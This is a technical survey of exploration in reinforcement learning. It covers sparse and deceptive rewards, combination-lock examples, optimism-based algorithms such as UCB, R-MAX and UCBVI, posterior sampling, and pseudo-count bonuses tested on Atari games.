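# Exploration and intrinsic motivation in deep reinforcement learning

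## What makes exploration hard for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot arm, or a board game. At each time step it observes the state of the environment, picks an action, and receives the next state and a number, the reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are separate attempts that run from a starting state to an end such as "game over". Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know.

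An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards. This sum is usually discounted, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is reduced to about 37% of its original size, and one 300 steps away to about 5%. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The action-value function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return for taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent that knew the best possible Q could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state.

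The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines it by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function, distribution over starting states and discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent typically knows which actions it can take but nothing about the transitions or rewards. In a small MDP, it can keep its estimates of Q in a table. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table because a task with camera images or game screens has too many states to list. The best-known such network is the deep Q-network (DQN).

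An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value (exploiting) may settle on a mediocre one, since it never learns how good the alternatives are. But trying alternatives (exploring) means giving up reward it already knows how to get. The usual compromise is epsilon-greedy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε, say 0.05, and otherwise exploits. This works tolerably well for a row of slot machines, which researchers call a bandit problem, because each pull immediately shows what the machine pays. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the loss relative to ideal play after T rounds as order T^(2/3), compared with √T for better methods. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 versus 1,000, up to constants. When a reward depends on a long run of choices, however, the performance of epsilon-greedy can be "disastrous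 rather than merely suboptimal", according to the same text.

### A lock with N steps

One example is a combination lock with N steps and two buttons. The correct button varies from step to step, and pressing the wrong one ends the episode. Pressing the correct button N times in a row earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. This is a tiny MDP. If the state is the number of correct presses so far, a lock with N = 20 has twenty states and two actions.

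For N = 20, a person who knew the rules would need at most 21 attempts, because every failed attempt reveals one more right button. An agent that presses at random succeeds in an episode with probability 2^-N, which is one in 1,048,576 for the same N. It therefore needs about a million episodes on average, and after that many it still has a 37% chance of never having seen the reward. Each added step doubles the average number of episodes, which reaches about 10^15 at N = 50. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) derives the same law for a chain of N states, where the agent needs N − 1 right moves and fails 2^(N−1) − 1 times on average before its first success. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the example back at least to a 1993 paper by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons.

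Before the first reward, epsilon-greedy does no better than random pressing. Suppose the agent starts with Q = 0 everywhere and uses Q-learning, which after every step moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. On a failed attempt, the reward and the next value are both 0, so the change is α(0 + 0 − 0) = 0. The two buttons stay tied at every step, so the greedy choice is random and the agent presses each button with probability 1/2, whatever ε is, as *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. The person with the 21 attempts learns from an episode ending early, but Q-learning can't, because ending early and going on both give a reward of 0.

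An untrained neural network rarely values actions exactly equally. It ranks an arbitrary action highest at each step, which usually makes exploration harder than a tie would. If that action is wrong at half the steps of a 20-step lock and ε is 0.1, the chance of opening the lock in one episode is 0.95^10 × 0.05^10, or about 6 in 10^14, until the rankings change.

Experiments support this arithmetic. The usual test is DeepSea, a version of the lock that *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) presents as a search for a chest on the sea floor. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that a plain actor-critic agent, which trains a policy and a value function side by side, could not get past a depth of about 14 within 100,000 episodes. At depth 14, random actions reach the goal about once in 16,384 (2^14) episodes. In *Bayesian Neural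 Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), Vashishtha ran standard DQN ten times at depth 20, for 10,000 episodes each, and it never reached the goal. Chance alone predicts roughly the same result, since 10,000 episodes with a one-in-a-million chance each give a run about a 1% chance of success.

Vashishtha's own method found the goal in all ten runs and settled on the right path after about 600 episodes. Before each episode, it draws one guess about the action values and keeps it until the episode ends. It also mixes imaginary transitions with positive rewards into the training data, so that unvisited states look promising. Without these imaginary transitions, it too failed in all ten runs. The method is an example of what researchers call deep exploration, which means planning over many steps to reach something informative rather than taking occasional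 random actions.

Such tests can mislead, though, because a long chain can be easy if its code is regular. *Double Uncertain Value Networks* includes two versions of the lock. Epsilon-greedy learning solved the one in which the same button was always correct, probably because a network that comes to favour a button in one state tends to favour it in all of them. It learned nothing, even on the shortest chain, when the correct button varied at random from step to step.

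Finding the reward is harder than remembering the way to it. Salimans and Chen (2018) showed this in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* by removing the search. On the same kind of lock, they started episodes one step from the end of a successful demonstration, then two steps from the end, and so on back to the beginning. Training time then grew with the square of N instead of exponentially. OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), calls finding the reward the exploration problem and remembering the way to it the learning problem. The method needs a demonstration and a simulator that can start from any point in it, and an agent on its own usually has neither.

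### Hard games, and two ways of being hard

Most tasks that people care about are more forgiving than a combination lock. They offer several routes to reward and allow some mistakes, and random actions can earn a lot of reward in them. Researchers have mostly measured how much by using games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, which a program can play through software called the Arcade Learning Environment. The agent typically sees the screen, chooses joystick moves and receives changes in the score as its reward. The usual set has 57 games.

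*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan et al., 2016) sorted Atari games by whether local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is enough to reach a high score. It then split the hard games into those with dense rewards, such as Ms. Pac-Man, and seven with sparse rewards: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Later papers reused this list, including *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) and *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018).

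This classification is only a rough guide, as its makers said. Ladosz, Weng and colleagues (2022), in another survey called *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count only three hard games and 54 easy ones. Whether a game is hard also depends partly on the learner. On Freeway, a game on the list in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, Bellemare and colleagues report that DQN with no special help scored about 30, while A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the game in parallel, scored 0.

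Montezuma's Revenge is the standard case of sparse reward, meaning reward that comes so seldom that random actions almost never find it. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room the player has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, go down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to a key, then go all the way back and open a door. The key pays 100 points and the door 300, and nothing before the key pays anything. Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of those five feats, and report that uniformly random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps. That is about as rare as success on an 18-step lock, where a random episode lasts two presses on average. Getting the key once is also only a start. Burda and colleagues note that rewards in this game lie hundreds of steps apart even under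 optimal play. After 50 million frames, the agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained without any aid to exploration had seen two rooms. (Later agents did far better.)

Rewards can also be deceptive, with early feedback leading the agent away from the behavior that would score highest. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) defines a hard-exploration problem as one with "very infrequent or deceptive feedback". Pitfall has both problems. The player runs through a jungle where rolling logs and open pits cost points, and the treasures are several screens away. Until the agent finds its first treasure, moving around only loses it points, so standing still looks like a good strategy. In tests by Bellemare and colleagues, A3C averaged −8.83 on Pitfall and DQN averaged −84.40. Adding an incentive to explore lowered A3C's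 average to −155.97. Stanley and Clune wrote in November 2018 that no algorithm before theirs had scored above 0 on the game.

Deceptive rewards can make the lock much harder to open. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) includes an "antishaped" version that gives a reward of 0.1 for a move into a dead end, a penalty of 1/H for each right move on a lock of H steps, and a reward of 5 for opening it. Opening the lock is still by far the best plan, with a net reward of about 4. But an agent that has never opened it will learn that the wrong button is better at every step, which is correct given its data. Under epsilon-greedy, it then presses the right button only by accident, with probability ε/2. For a deterministic lock with 20 steps and ε = 0.1, its chance of success per episode is about one in 10^26, compared with about one in a million for an agent that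 presses buttons at random and learns nothing.

Rewards can be deceptive even without penalties. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a test problem in which the agent's first action commits it to one of two locks. One lock gives a reward of 0.25 at the end, and the other gives 1.0. If the agent happens to open the 0.25 lock first, that reward encourages it to keep going back.

Deceptive reward is also harder to detect. *Double Uncertain Value Networks* proposes measuring a task's difficulty by how much returns vary under a random policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, as on the lock, nearly every attempt gets the same return, so both count as hard by this measure. But small early rewards make the returns vary more, so a deceptive task can look easy.

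### Adding a reward for exploring

If a task gives rewards too rarely, the designer can add rewards or penalties by hand, which is called reward shaping. For example, a search-and-rescue robot might lose a point for every step it takes before finding the victim. Reward shaping takes skill and knowledge of the task. Ladosz and colleagues warn that too much punishment can stop an agent from moving at all, and too much reward can make it repeat the same action forever.

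The alternative is intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience without any knowledge of the task. For instance, it may reward itself for reaching a state it has seldom seen. Extrinsic reward comes from the task itself, such as points in a game. The name comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation is the drive to do something for its own sake. Psychologists began studying it in the 1950s, partly to explain why exploration happens without an external reward. Hao and colleagues note that developmental psychologists regard it as the main driver of early human development. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into machine learning in the early 1990s.

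Most methods simply add the two rewards. At each step the agent learns from

r = e + βi

where e is the extrinsic reward, i the intrinsic reward, and β a number that sets how much exploring is worth in the currency of the task. In this role the intrinsic reward is called an exploration bonus. Bellemare and colleagues chose β by trying several values, and ended with 0.05 for their DQN agent and 0.01 for A3C. Burda and colleagues write r = e + i, with the weight folded into i.

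Until the lock opens, the extrinsic reward is still 0 but i is not, so the sum gives the agent a reward to learn from. After a few episodes the agent has seen the end of an episode many times and the second step less often, so pressing the right first button now earns more than pressing the wrong one. The agent learns to press the right button, reaches the second step nearly every time, and learns the next button in the same way. It finds the buttons one after another, and the number of episodes this takes grows as a low power of N. Theorems make this precise for small MDPs.

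With a novelty bonus added, the agent no longer maximises the intended reward. If the bonus's weight β is too small, the bonus has no effect, and if β is too large, the agent may prefer novelty to the task. *Double Uncertain Value Networks* gives the example of an agent that keeps walking around a room it already understands because every angle gives it a new picture.

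## How much exploration is enough in theory?

An exploration bonus must be large enough to make the agent retry actions whose value it has estimated poorly, and must fade once those estimates are accurate. For tasks with few enough states to list, researchers have proved how large the bonus should be and how fast it may fade. Their proofs build on the bandit problem.

### Optimism on slot machines

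Suppose a slot machine's payouts lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has played it n times. The average payout so far may be misleading, but the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, a standard result in probability, limits by how much. The chance that the average falls short of the true mean by c or more is at most e^(−2nc²). An agent that accepts a small chance δ of being wrong can set this expression equal to δ and solve for c:

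c = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The margin of error in the average payout shrinks as one over the square root of the number of plays, so halving it takes four times as many plays. Lucky and unlucky payouts partly cancel, so the total of n independent payouts typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order √n. Dividing by n to get the average leaves an error of order 1/√n.

Optimism in the face of uncertainty means treating each action as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow, and then taking the best one. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this into a rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". After t plays in all, the agent picks the machine with the highest

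average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where n counts the plays of that machine. A machine can score highly because it pays well or because the agent has hardly tried it. In the second case, playing it narrows the margin, and the score drops if the machine is poor.

Let Δ be the gap between a poor machine's mean and the best mean. Once the agent has played the poor machine 8 ln t / Δ² times, that machine's margin has shrunk to Δ/2. From then on, it can outscore the best machine only if one of the two averages lies outside its margin, and the probability of this is at most t^−4 for each average. The number of wasted plays therefore grows only logarithmically with t, and so the regret, which is the expected reward lost by not playing the best machine every time, does too. Lai and Robbins had proved in 1985 that no method can achieve slower growth.

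Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε has regret that grows in proportion to t. If two machines pay 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.8, and ε is 0.1, the agent picks the worse machine on at least 5% of plays on average. Its expected regret over a million plays is therefore at least 5,000, while the bound for UCB1 is about 1,106. Lowering ε in proportion to 1/t avoids this linear growth. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, that version did best on almost every problem when well tuned, but its performance fell off quickly when poorly tuned.

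### Optimism over many steps

In an MDP, the informative action may lie many steps away, so the agent has to plan a route to it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), the first method proven to do this in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the task. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. After enough visits, the state counts as known. The agent keeps a model of the known states and treats all the others as a single extra state.

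When the agent reaches a known state, it computes two plans, one that earns the most reward without leaving the known states and one that is most likely to leave them within T steps. At least one of the two has to be good. If the best possible policy earns nearly all its reward inside the known states, the first plan can match it. Otherwise the best policy often leaves them, so the second plan can too. Each escape adds a visit to an unknown state, and all states become known after a limited number of such visits.

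In R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent starts with a model in which every action in every state leads to a fictitious state that pays the maximum reward forever. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the fictitious outcome with what it observed. It always follows a single plan, the best one under its current model, which either earns near-optimal reward in the real task or leads to something it does not yet know.

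The 20-step lock has 40 state-action pairs, two buttons at each of 20 steps. If the agent knows that the lock is deterministic, it can learn what a button does from one press. Until the lock opens, no pair it has tried has given a reward, so the best plan always leads to an untried pair. The agent therefore tries at least one new pair in each episode, and 40 episodes are enough, compared with about a million for random pressing. It needs even fewer than 40, because it has no reason to repeat a wrong press and so fails at most 20 times, just as a person who knows the rules would.

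When outcomes are random, the agent learns little from one try. The proof for R-MAX therefore requires (4NTR/ε)³ tries of each action, where N is the number of states, R the maximum reward, ε the tolerated error and T the time a good policy takes to approach its long-run average reward. For 20 states, T = 20, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 trillion tries. Practitioners can require fewer, but Rao and Whiteson found that R-MAX still performs poorly in practice, because the agent explores each state at random until it has learned enough about that state.

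A smoother alternative is to let the optimism fade with every visit. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proposed MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus). The agent estimates rewards and transitions from its data and solves

Q(s, a) = average reward + γ × (average value of the next state) + β / √N(s, a)

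where N(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s. This is the slot-machine margin again, applied to returns. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discounted return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the margin is 1/(1 − γ) times wider:

β = √(ln(2SAm/δ) / 2) / (1 − γ)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the agent learns from m visits to each state-action pair. Dividing δ by 2SAm keeps the total chance of error across all the agent's estimates small.

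For a task the size of the 20-step lock, with γ = 0.99, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives β ≈ 267. After 100 visits the bonus is still about 27 times the largest possible one-step reward. Bellemare and colleagues gave their DQN agent a bonus of nearly the same form, but with a β about 5,000 times smaller.

### Two ways to count mistakes

Strehl and Littman proved that MBIE-EB is PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". A method is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal is at most polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The definition allows these steps to come at any time, because an agent may act well for a long time before it reaches a part of the task that it must learn from scratch.

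For MBIE-EB the limit is of order S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)^6), ignoring logarithms. On the 20-step lock with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 8 × 10^17 steps, whereas random pressing finds the reward in about 2 million. The guarantee is still useful because the limit grows slowly with the length of the lock. Each extra step in the lock doubles the time for random pressing but adds only a few per cent to the limit, which becomes smaller than the random-pressing time once the lock has about 62 steps. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) relaxes the PAC-MDP conditions because practical agents need satisfactory behaviour soon and have little use for near-optimal behaviour after a very long time.

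Regret measures all the reward the agent loses while learning. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) analyses UCRL2, an algorithm that plans for the most rewarding MDP that is still plausible given the agent's data. After T steps its regret is at most of order DS√(AT), again ignoring logarithms. The diameter D is the average number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart, taking the fastest route. If some mistake in a task is irreversible, the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

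They also proved that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(DSAT) on some MDP. With 20 states and a diameter of 20, this lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of 20. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) closed the corresponding gap for tasks with episodes of fixed length H. Its method, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), has regret of order √(HSAT) once T is large, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors on every task.

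Most of this formula follows from the margin of error. If the agent loses about 1/√n in reward on its nth visit to a state-action pair, its total loss over n visits is 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, or about 2√n. Spreading T steps evenly over SA pairs gives a total loss of about 2√(SAT). The remaining factor, √H, is there because one wrong action can spoil the rest of an episode.

Dividing the regret by T gives the average loss per step. To bring this below ε, the agent needs about HSA/ε² steps. Doubling the number of states doubles the experience needed, because in the worst case nothing learned in one state applies to another. Doubling the number of actions or the length of episodes has the same effect, while halving ε quadruples the number of steps. In discounted tasks, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) gives matching bounds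 of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the regret by about 32.

UCBVI has a better bound because it uses a tighter bonus. UCRL2 has to estimate the whole distribution over next states, which is S numbers for every state-action pair. UCBVI puts a confidence interval around just the expected value of the next state, which is what matters for planning, and this reduces the factor of S in the bound to √S. UCBVI also improves the dependence on H by using the observed variance of that value instead of assuming the maximum variance at every step. The variance can't be at its maximum at all H steps, because the variances along an episode add up to the variance of the whole return.

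The theorem guarantees the optimal rate only when T is at least H³S³A, which is 128 million steps for the 20-step lock.

### Bonuses that fade too fast

A bonus of β/N would shrink much faster than β/√N and leave the agent more time to earn reward. But Kolter and Ng (2009) proved in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* that it shrinks too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee. For any bonus no larger than β/N^p with p above 1/2, there is an MDP where the agent has a greater than 0.15 probability of staying clearly suboptimal for an unlimited number of steps.

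Their proof uses a bandit with two machines. One pays at random, and the other pays a fixed, known amount slightly below the first one's mean. Say the random machine pays 0 or 1 with equal chance and the fixed one always pays 0.499. After 10,000 plays the random machine's average typically strays from 0.5 by about 0.005. With β = 1, a 1/N bonus adds only 0.0001, so there is about a 41% chance that the random machine looks worse at that point. The agent then switches to the fixed machine, collects no more data on the random one and never finds out. A 1/√N bonus adds 0.01 and brings the chance down to about 1.4%. (A logarithmic factor, as in UCB1, would reduce it further.)

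Kolter and Ng judged 1/N bonuses against a Bayesian ideal, an agent that starts with a prior (a probability for every possible MDP), updates it with each observation and maximises expected reward over a fixed horizon. Computing this ideal is infeasible for all but tiny tasks, but an agent with a bonus of β/(1 + N) performs close to it on all but a polynomial number of steps. That bound grows with S, while the PAC-MDP bounds of the time grew with S². The Bayesian ideal fails the PAC-MDP test because it stops exploring when it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain within its horizon. The agent in the two-machine example gives up 0.001 per play, which a sensible gambler with limited time might accept.

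### Acting on one random guess

Posterior sampling explores without a bonus. The agent keeps a posterior, the updated version of its prior, over possible MDPs. Before each episode it draws one MDP from the posterior, then acts as if that MDP were real until the episode ends. The idea goes back to William Thompson's 1933 proposal for choosing between medical treatments. On the lock, an agent that knows the rules would draw a code consistent with everything seen so far. It guesses each new button correctly half the time and learns from each error, so it fails 10 times on average before it succeeds. Azar and colleagues note that the first guarantees for this method covered only Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over the prior.

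An agent learning from game screens cannot maintain a posterior over all the MDPs consistent with what it has seen. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, the source of the DeepSea test, instead randomises the value function directly. Before each episode, the agent adds random noise to the rewards in its data and fits a new value function to the result. The noise averages out where data are plentiful, so successive fits agree there, but they differ where data are scarce. Eventually one fit assigns an unexplored route a high enough value that the agent follows it to the end.

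Bootstrapped DQN, which Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a version of posterior sampling for neural networks that needs less computation. One network has several output layers, or heads, each with its own estimate of Q. The heads start from different random weights and can train on different random subsets of the data. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and uses it to choose actions until the episode ends.

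Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of N states, where the agent can move left or right. It starts near the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001, while the right end gives a reward of 1. An episode lasts N + 9 steps, so the agent must move right on almost every step to reach the right end in time. Plain DQN failed on long chains, as did an agent that used the same heads but picked a new one at every step and another that combined all the heads into a single policy. The agent that kept one head per episode continued to learn as the chain grew, and the time it needed did not rise exponentially.

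The comparison isolates commitment as the cause, because the failing variants had the same network and the same variety among their heads. An agent that changes its plan at every step reverses direction too often to get anywhere. But commitment is not enough if the agent has seen only zero rewards, because every subset of its data then also contains only zeros, and training pulls all the heads towards the same predictions. The variety then has to come from outside the data. Vashishtha's imaginary rewarding transitions supply it on DeepSea, and later work by Osband's group adds a fixed random network to each head for the same purpose.

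### When states share features

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless for a task with more states than the agent will ever visit. The agent has to carry what it learns in one state over to similar ones. The simplest case for theory is a linear MDP, in which a known list of d features describes each state-action pair, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. LSVI-UCB, a method that Chi Jin and colleagues published in 2020, fits Q by linear regression and adds the bonus

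β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

Here φ is the pair's feature vector, and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all past data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The bonus is large when φ points in a direction that past data hardly cover. Researchers call it elliptical because the vectors with equal bonus form an ellipsoid, stretched in the well-explored directions.

If every pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, then Λ has the visit counts on its diagonal and the bonus becomes β/√N, apart from the small constant. The elliptical bonus therefore acts like a count-based bonus that generalises across pairs. The regret with this bonus is of order √(d³H³T), which does not depend on the number of states S.

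In reward-free exploration, the agent first explores without any reward and must then be able to plan well for whatever reward function it receives. In another 2020 paper by Chi Jin and colleagues, the agent treats each state in turn as the only goal, learns to reach it, and then gathers data with a mixture of the policies it has learned. The number of episodes this requires grows with S². According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), linear growth in S is enough if the possible rewards are fixed in advance and there aren't too many of them. The extra factor of S arises for the same reason as the gap between UCRL2 and UCBVI. For one known reward, the agent needs only the expected value of the next state, but an arbitrary future reward could depend on any of the S transition probabilities.

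### What carries over to deep networks

Kearns and Singh noted that their theory requires the agent to observe the true state and the states to be few enough to list. Deep reinforcement learning usually meets neither condition. In many games almost every screen is new, so the visit count N stays near 1 and the bonus β/√N is about the same everywhere.

The linear theory does not fill the gap, because it assumes features that are correct and never change. A neural network revises its features throughout training, so a matrix Λ built from earlier features provides little information about the current ones. UCBVI also solves its model exactly before every episode, whereas a deep agent makes only small updates to its weights, so a bonus at a distant state may take a long time to affect the first action. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) studied networks that estimate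 a value together with its epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove. It found practical difficulties in representing that uncertainty, passing it back from later states to earlier ones and optimising against it. DEVOTE, an algorithm that addresses each difficulty, outperformed strong exploration methods on hard benchmarks, though this is experimental evidence and not a regret bound.

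Other recent work derives the bonus from Bayesian statistics. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) studies bonuses based on information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. It proves that these bonuses go to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain, even if outcomes remain random.

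Information gain may fade too fast, however. After N observations of a random quantity, the agent's estimate typically has a width proportional to 1/√N. The estimate's entropy is the logarithm of that width plus a constant, so the next observation reduces it by about 1/(2N). This reduction is the raw information gain, and it fades at the rate that Kolter and Ng ruled out for PAC-MDP guarantees. Its square root fades at the safe rate of 1/√N. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* lists a Bayesian regret bound for a method based on the square root, and notes that the information-gain bonuses common in deep reinforcement learning have no regret guarantee.

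For discounted MDPs, *EUBRL* (2025) shows that a Bayesian method can achieve near-optimal regret and sample complexity. The method uses epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration and gives less weight to reward estimates based on little data. For large state spaces, *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes information gain in closed form from random features of the state. These features are not trained, which avoids the problem of a moving Λ. How well the bonus works depends on whether the features treat the right states as similar.

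## How can an agent count states it never sees twice?

To count visits, an agent needs a way to tell when two states are the same. Checking whether two game screens are identical doesn't help much. In Freeway, the chicken may cross the road a thousand times, but the cars are in different places nearly every time, so a table with one entry per screen would treat almost every crossing as a new state. Bellemare and colleagues reduced each Atari screen to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, but that still leaves about 10^1593 possible images. A useful count for a screen has to rise when the agent sees similar screens, so every method in this section needs a definition of similarity, whether explicit or implicit.

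### A count from two probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues start from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible screen on the basis of the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ its probability after the model has trained on that one extra sighting. If the model were a plain table with N sightings of this screen among n in total, the two probabilities would be

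ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues keep these equations for any density model and treat N and n as unknowns. Putting N = ρn into the second equation gives n = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the pseudo-count. With ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, it equals 2, the correct count for a screen seen twice in 100 observations. The bonus in their DQN agent, 0.05 / √(N + 0.01), is then about 0.035. The 0.01 avoids division by zero and caps the bonus at 0.5.

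The pseudo-count depends mainly on the percentage by which one sighting raises a state's probability. Suppose the model gives a new screen a probability of 0.001 because its parts are familiar. If seeing the screen once raises this to 0.0011, its pseudo-count is about 10, even though the agent had never seen it before. If the probability had doubled instead, the pseudo-count would be about 1.

The logarithm of this relative rise, ln ρ′ − ln ρ, is the prediction gain (PG). When ρ′ is small, N is approximately 1 / (e^PG − 1). In the example with two sightings, the prediction gain is about 0.40 and the approximation gives 2.06.

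Prediction gain connects the pseudo-count to information gain. Suppose the density model is a weighted mixture of simpler models, and Bayes' rule shifts the weights towards those that predict well. Information gain then measures how far one new screen shifts the weights. If seeing a screen never lowers the probability that any of the simpler models gives it (a property called "learning-positive"), Bellemare and colleagues prove that

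information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N, and prediction gain ≤ 1/√N

A bonus of 1/√N is therefore at least as large as the information gain. Kolter and Ng's result suggests that agents explore too little when their bonuses are limited to 1/N, and an experiment on 60 Atari games supported this. After 200 million frames, A3C agents with the 1/√N bonus outperformed those with a 1/N bonus or prediction gain, even though each bonus had its own tuned weight.

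The theorem gives only upper limits, so a large pseudo-count means that the density model has little left to learn from a screen, but a small one does not mean that it has much to learn. The information also concerns only which screens appear, not what actions do or where the rewards are. The theorem does not provide a guarantee outside small MDPs, though Bellemare and colleagues were confident that pseudo-counts could support such guarantees.

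### Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge

The density model was CTS (context tree switching). It predicts each pixel from up to four neighbours, to its left and in the row above, and multiplies the pixel probabilities to get the probability of the whole screen. A screen therefore looks familiar if its small patches have all appeared before in the same places, even in a new combination. Each location has its own predictor, so a pattern learned in one corner of the screen does not help in another. The model also gives a pixel of scenery the same weight as a pixel of the player.

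To test pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues had the Freeway chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk up for 250,000, and then do both again. They tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen, which the chicken did with the cars in many different positions. The pseudo-count was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the real count. It also rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken never crossed, because the screen looks similar whether the chicken is at the start or the top. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts for both positions were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio differed from the ratio of the real counts.

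A second theorem explains the mismatch. If the model learns at a suitable rate, the pseudo-count of each state eventually becomes a fixed multiple of its real count, but the multiple can vary from state to state. So the agent may get a larger bonus in one state than in another it has visited equally often.

On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent given a bonus based on these rough counts explored 15 rooms within 50 million frames, compared with two without the bonus. Its average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, higher than any previously published result. By then, one run consistently reached 6,600 points.

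This result also depended on a change to the learning rule. Bellemare and colleagues based each update partly on the usual Q-learning target and partly on the Monte Carlo return, the total discounted reward the agent collected over the rest of the episode. This lets a distant bonus affect the value estimates of early actions at once, before the bonus has faded. Without this change, the agent still explored more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. A3C with the same kind of bonus averaged only 1,127 points after 200 million frames.

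### A better model of images

PixelCNN is a neural network that also predicts each pixel from those before it, but it uses pixels from a wider area and applies the same filters everywhere. What it learns about an object in one part of the screen can therefore apply in other parts. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* used a small version of PixelCNN to test whether a more accurate density model would improve exploration.

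Pseudo-counts assume that the model trains on each screen exactly once, in order, and that its updates shrink as 1/n. Neural networks usually train on random batches with a learning rate that falls much more slowly, if at all. With a fixed learning rate, a screen's pseudo-count can stop growing even though the agent keeps seeing the screen. Suppose that after each screen the model moves that screen's probability a fraction α of the way to 1, and every other screen's probability the same fraction of the way to 0. A screen with probability ρ then has a pseudo-count of N = ρ(1 − α) / α. If α = 0.001, a screen that makes up 2% of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 20 after both 10,000 and 100 million frames.

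The researchers trained PixelCNN on one screen at a time with a constant learning rate, and multiplied its prediction gain by 0.1/√n to make the bonus fade. When a training step overshot and made the screen less probable, they set the prediction gain to zero, so the agent received no bonus. These fixes worked in practice, but they weaken the link between the bonus and real counts. Because n is the model's total number of updates, a screen the agent discovers late gets a smaller bonus than one it discovered early with the same prediction gain.

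The DQN agent with PixelCNN reached a higher maximum score than the one with CTS in 52 of 57 Atari games. It scored 15,807 against 8,359 on Private Eye and 1,356 against 82 on Venture, but CTS did better on Montezuma's Revenge, with 3,706 against 2,514. These figures are averages over three runs of the best score within 150 million frames. On the hardest sparse-reward games, neither the PixelCNN bonus nor the Monte Carlo return gave a significant benefit alone, but using both led to rapid progress.

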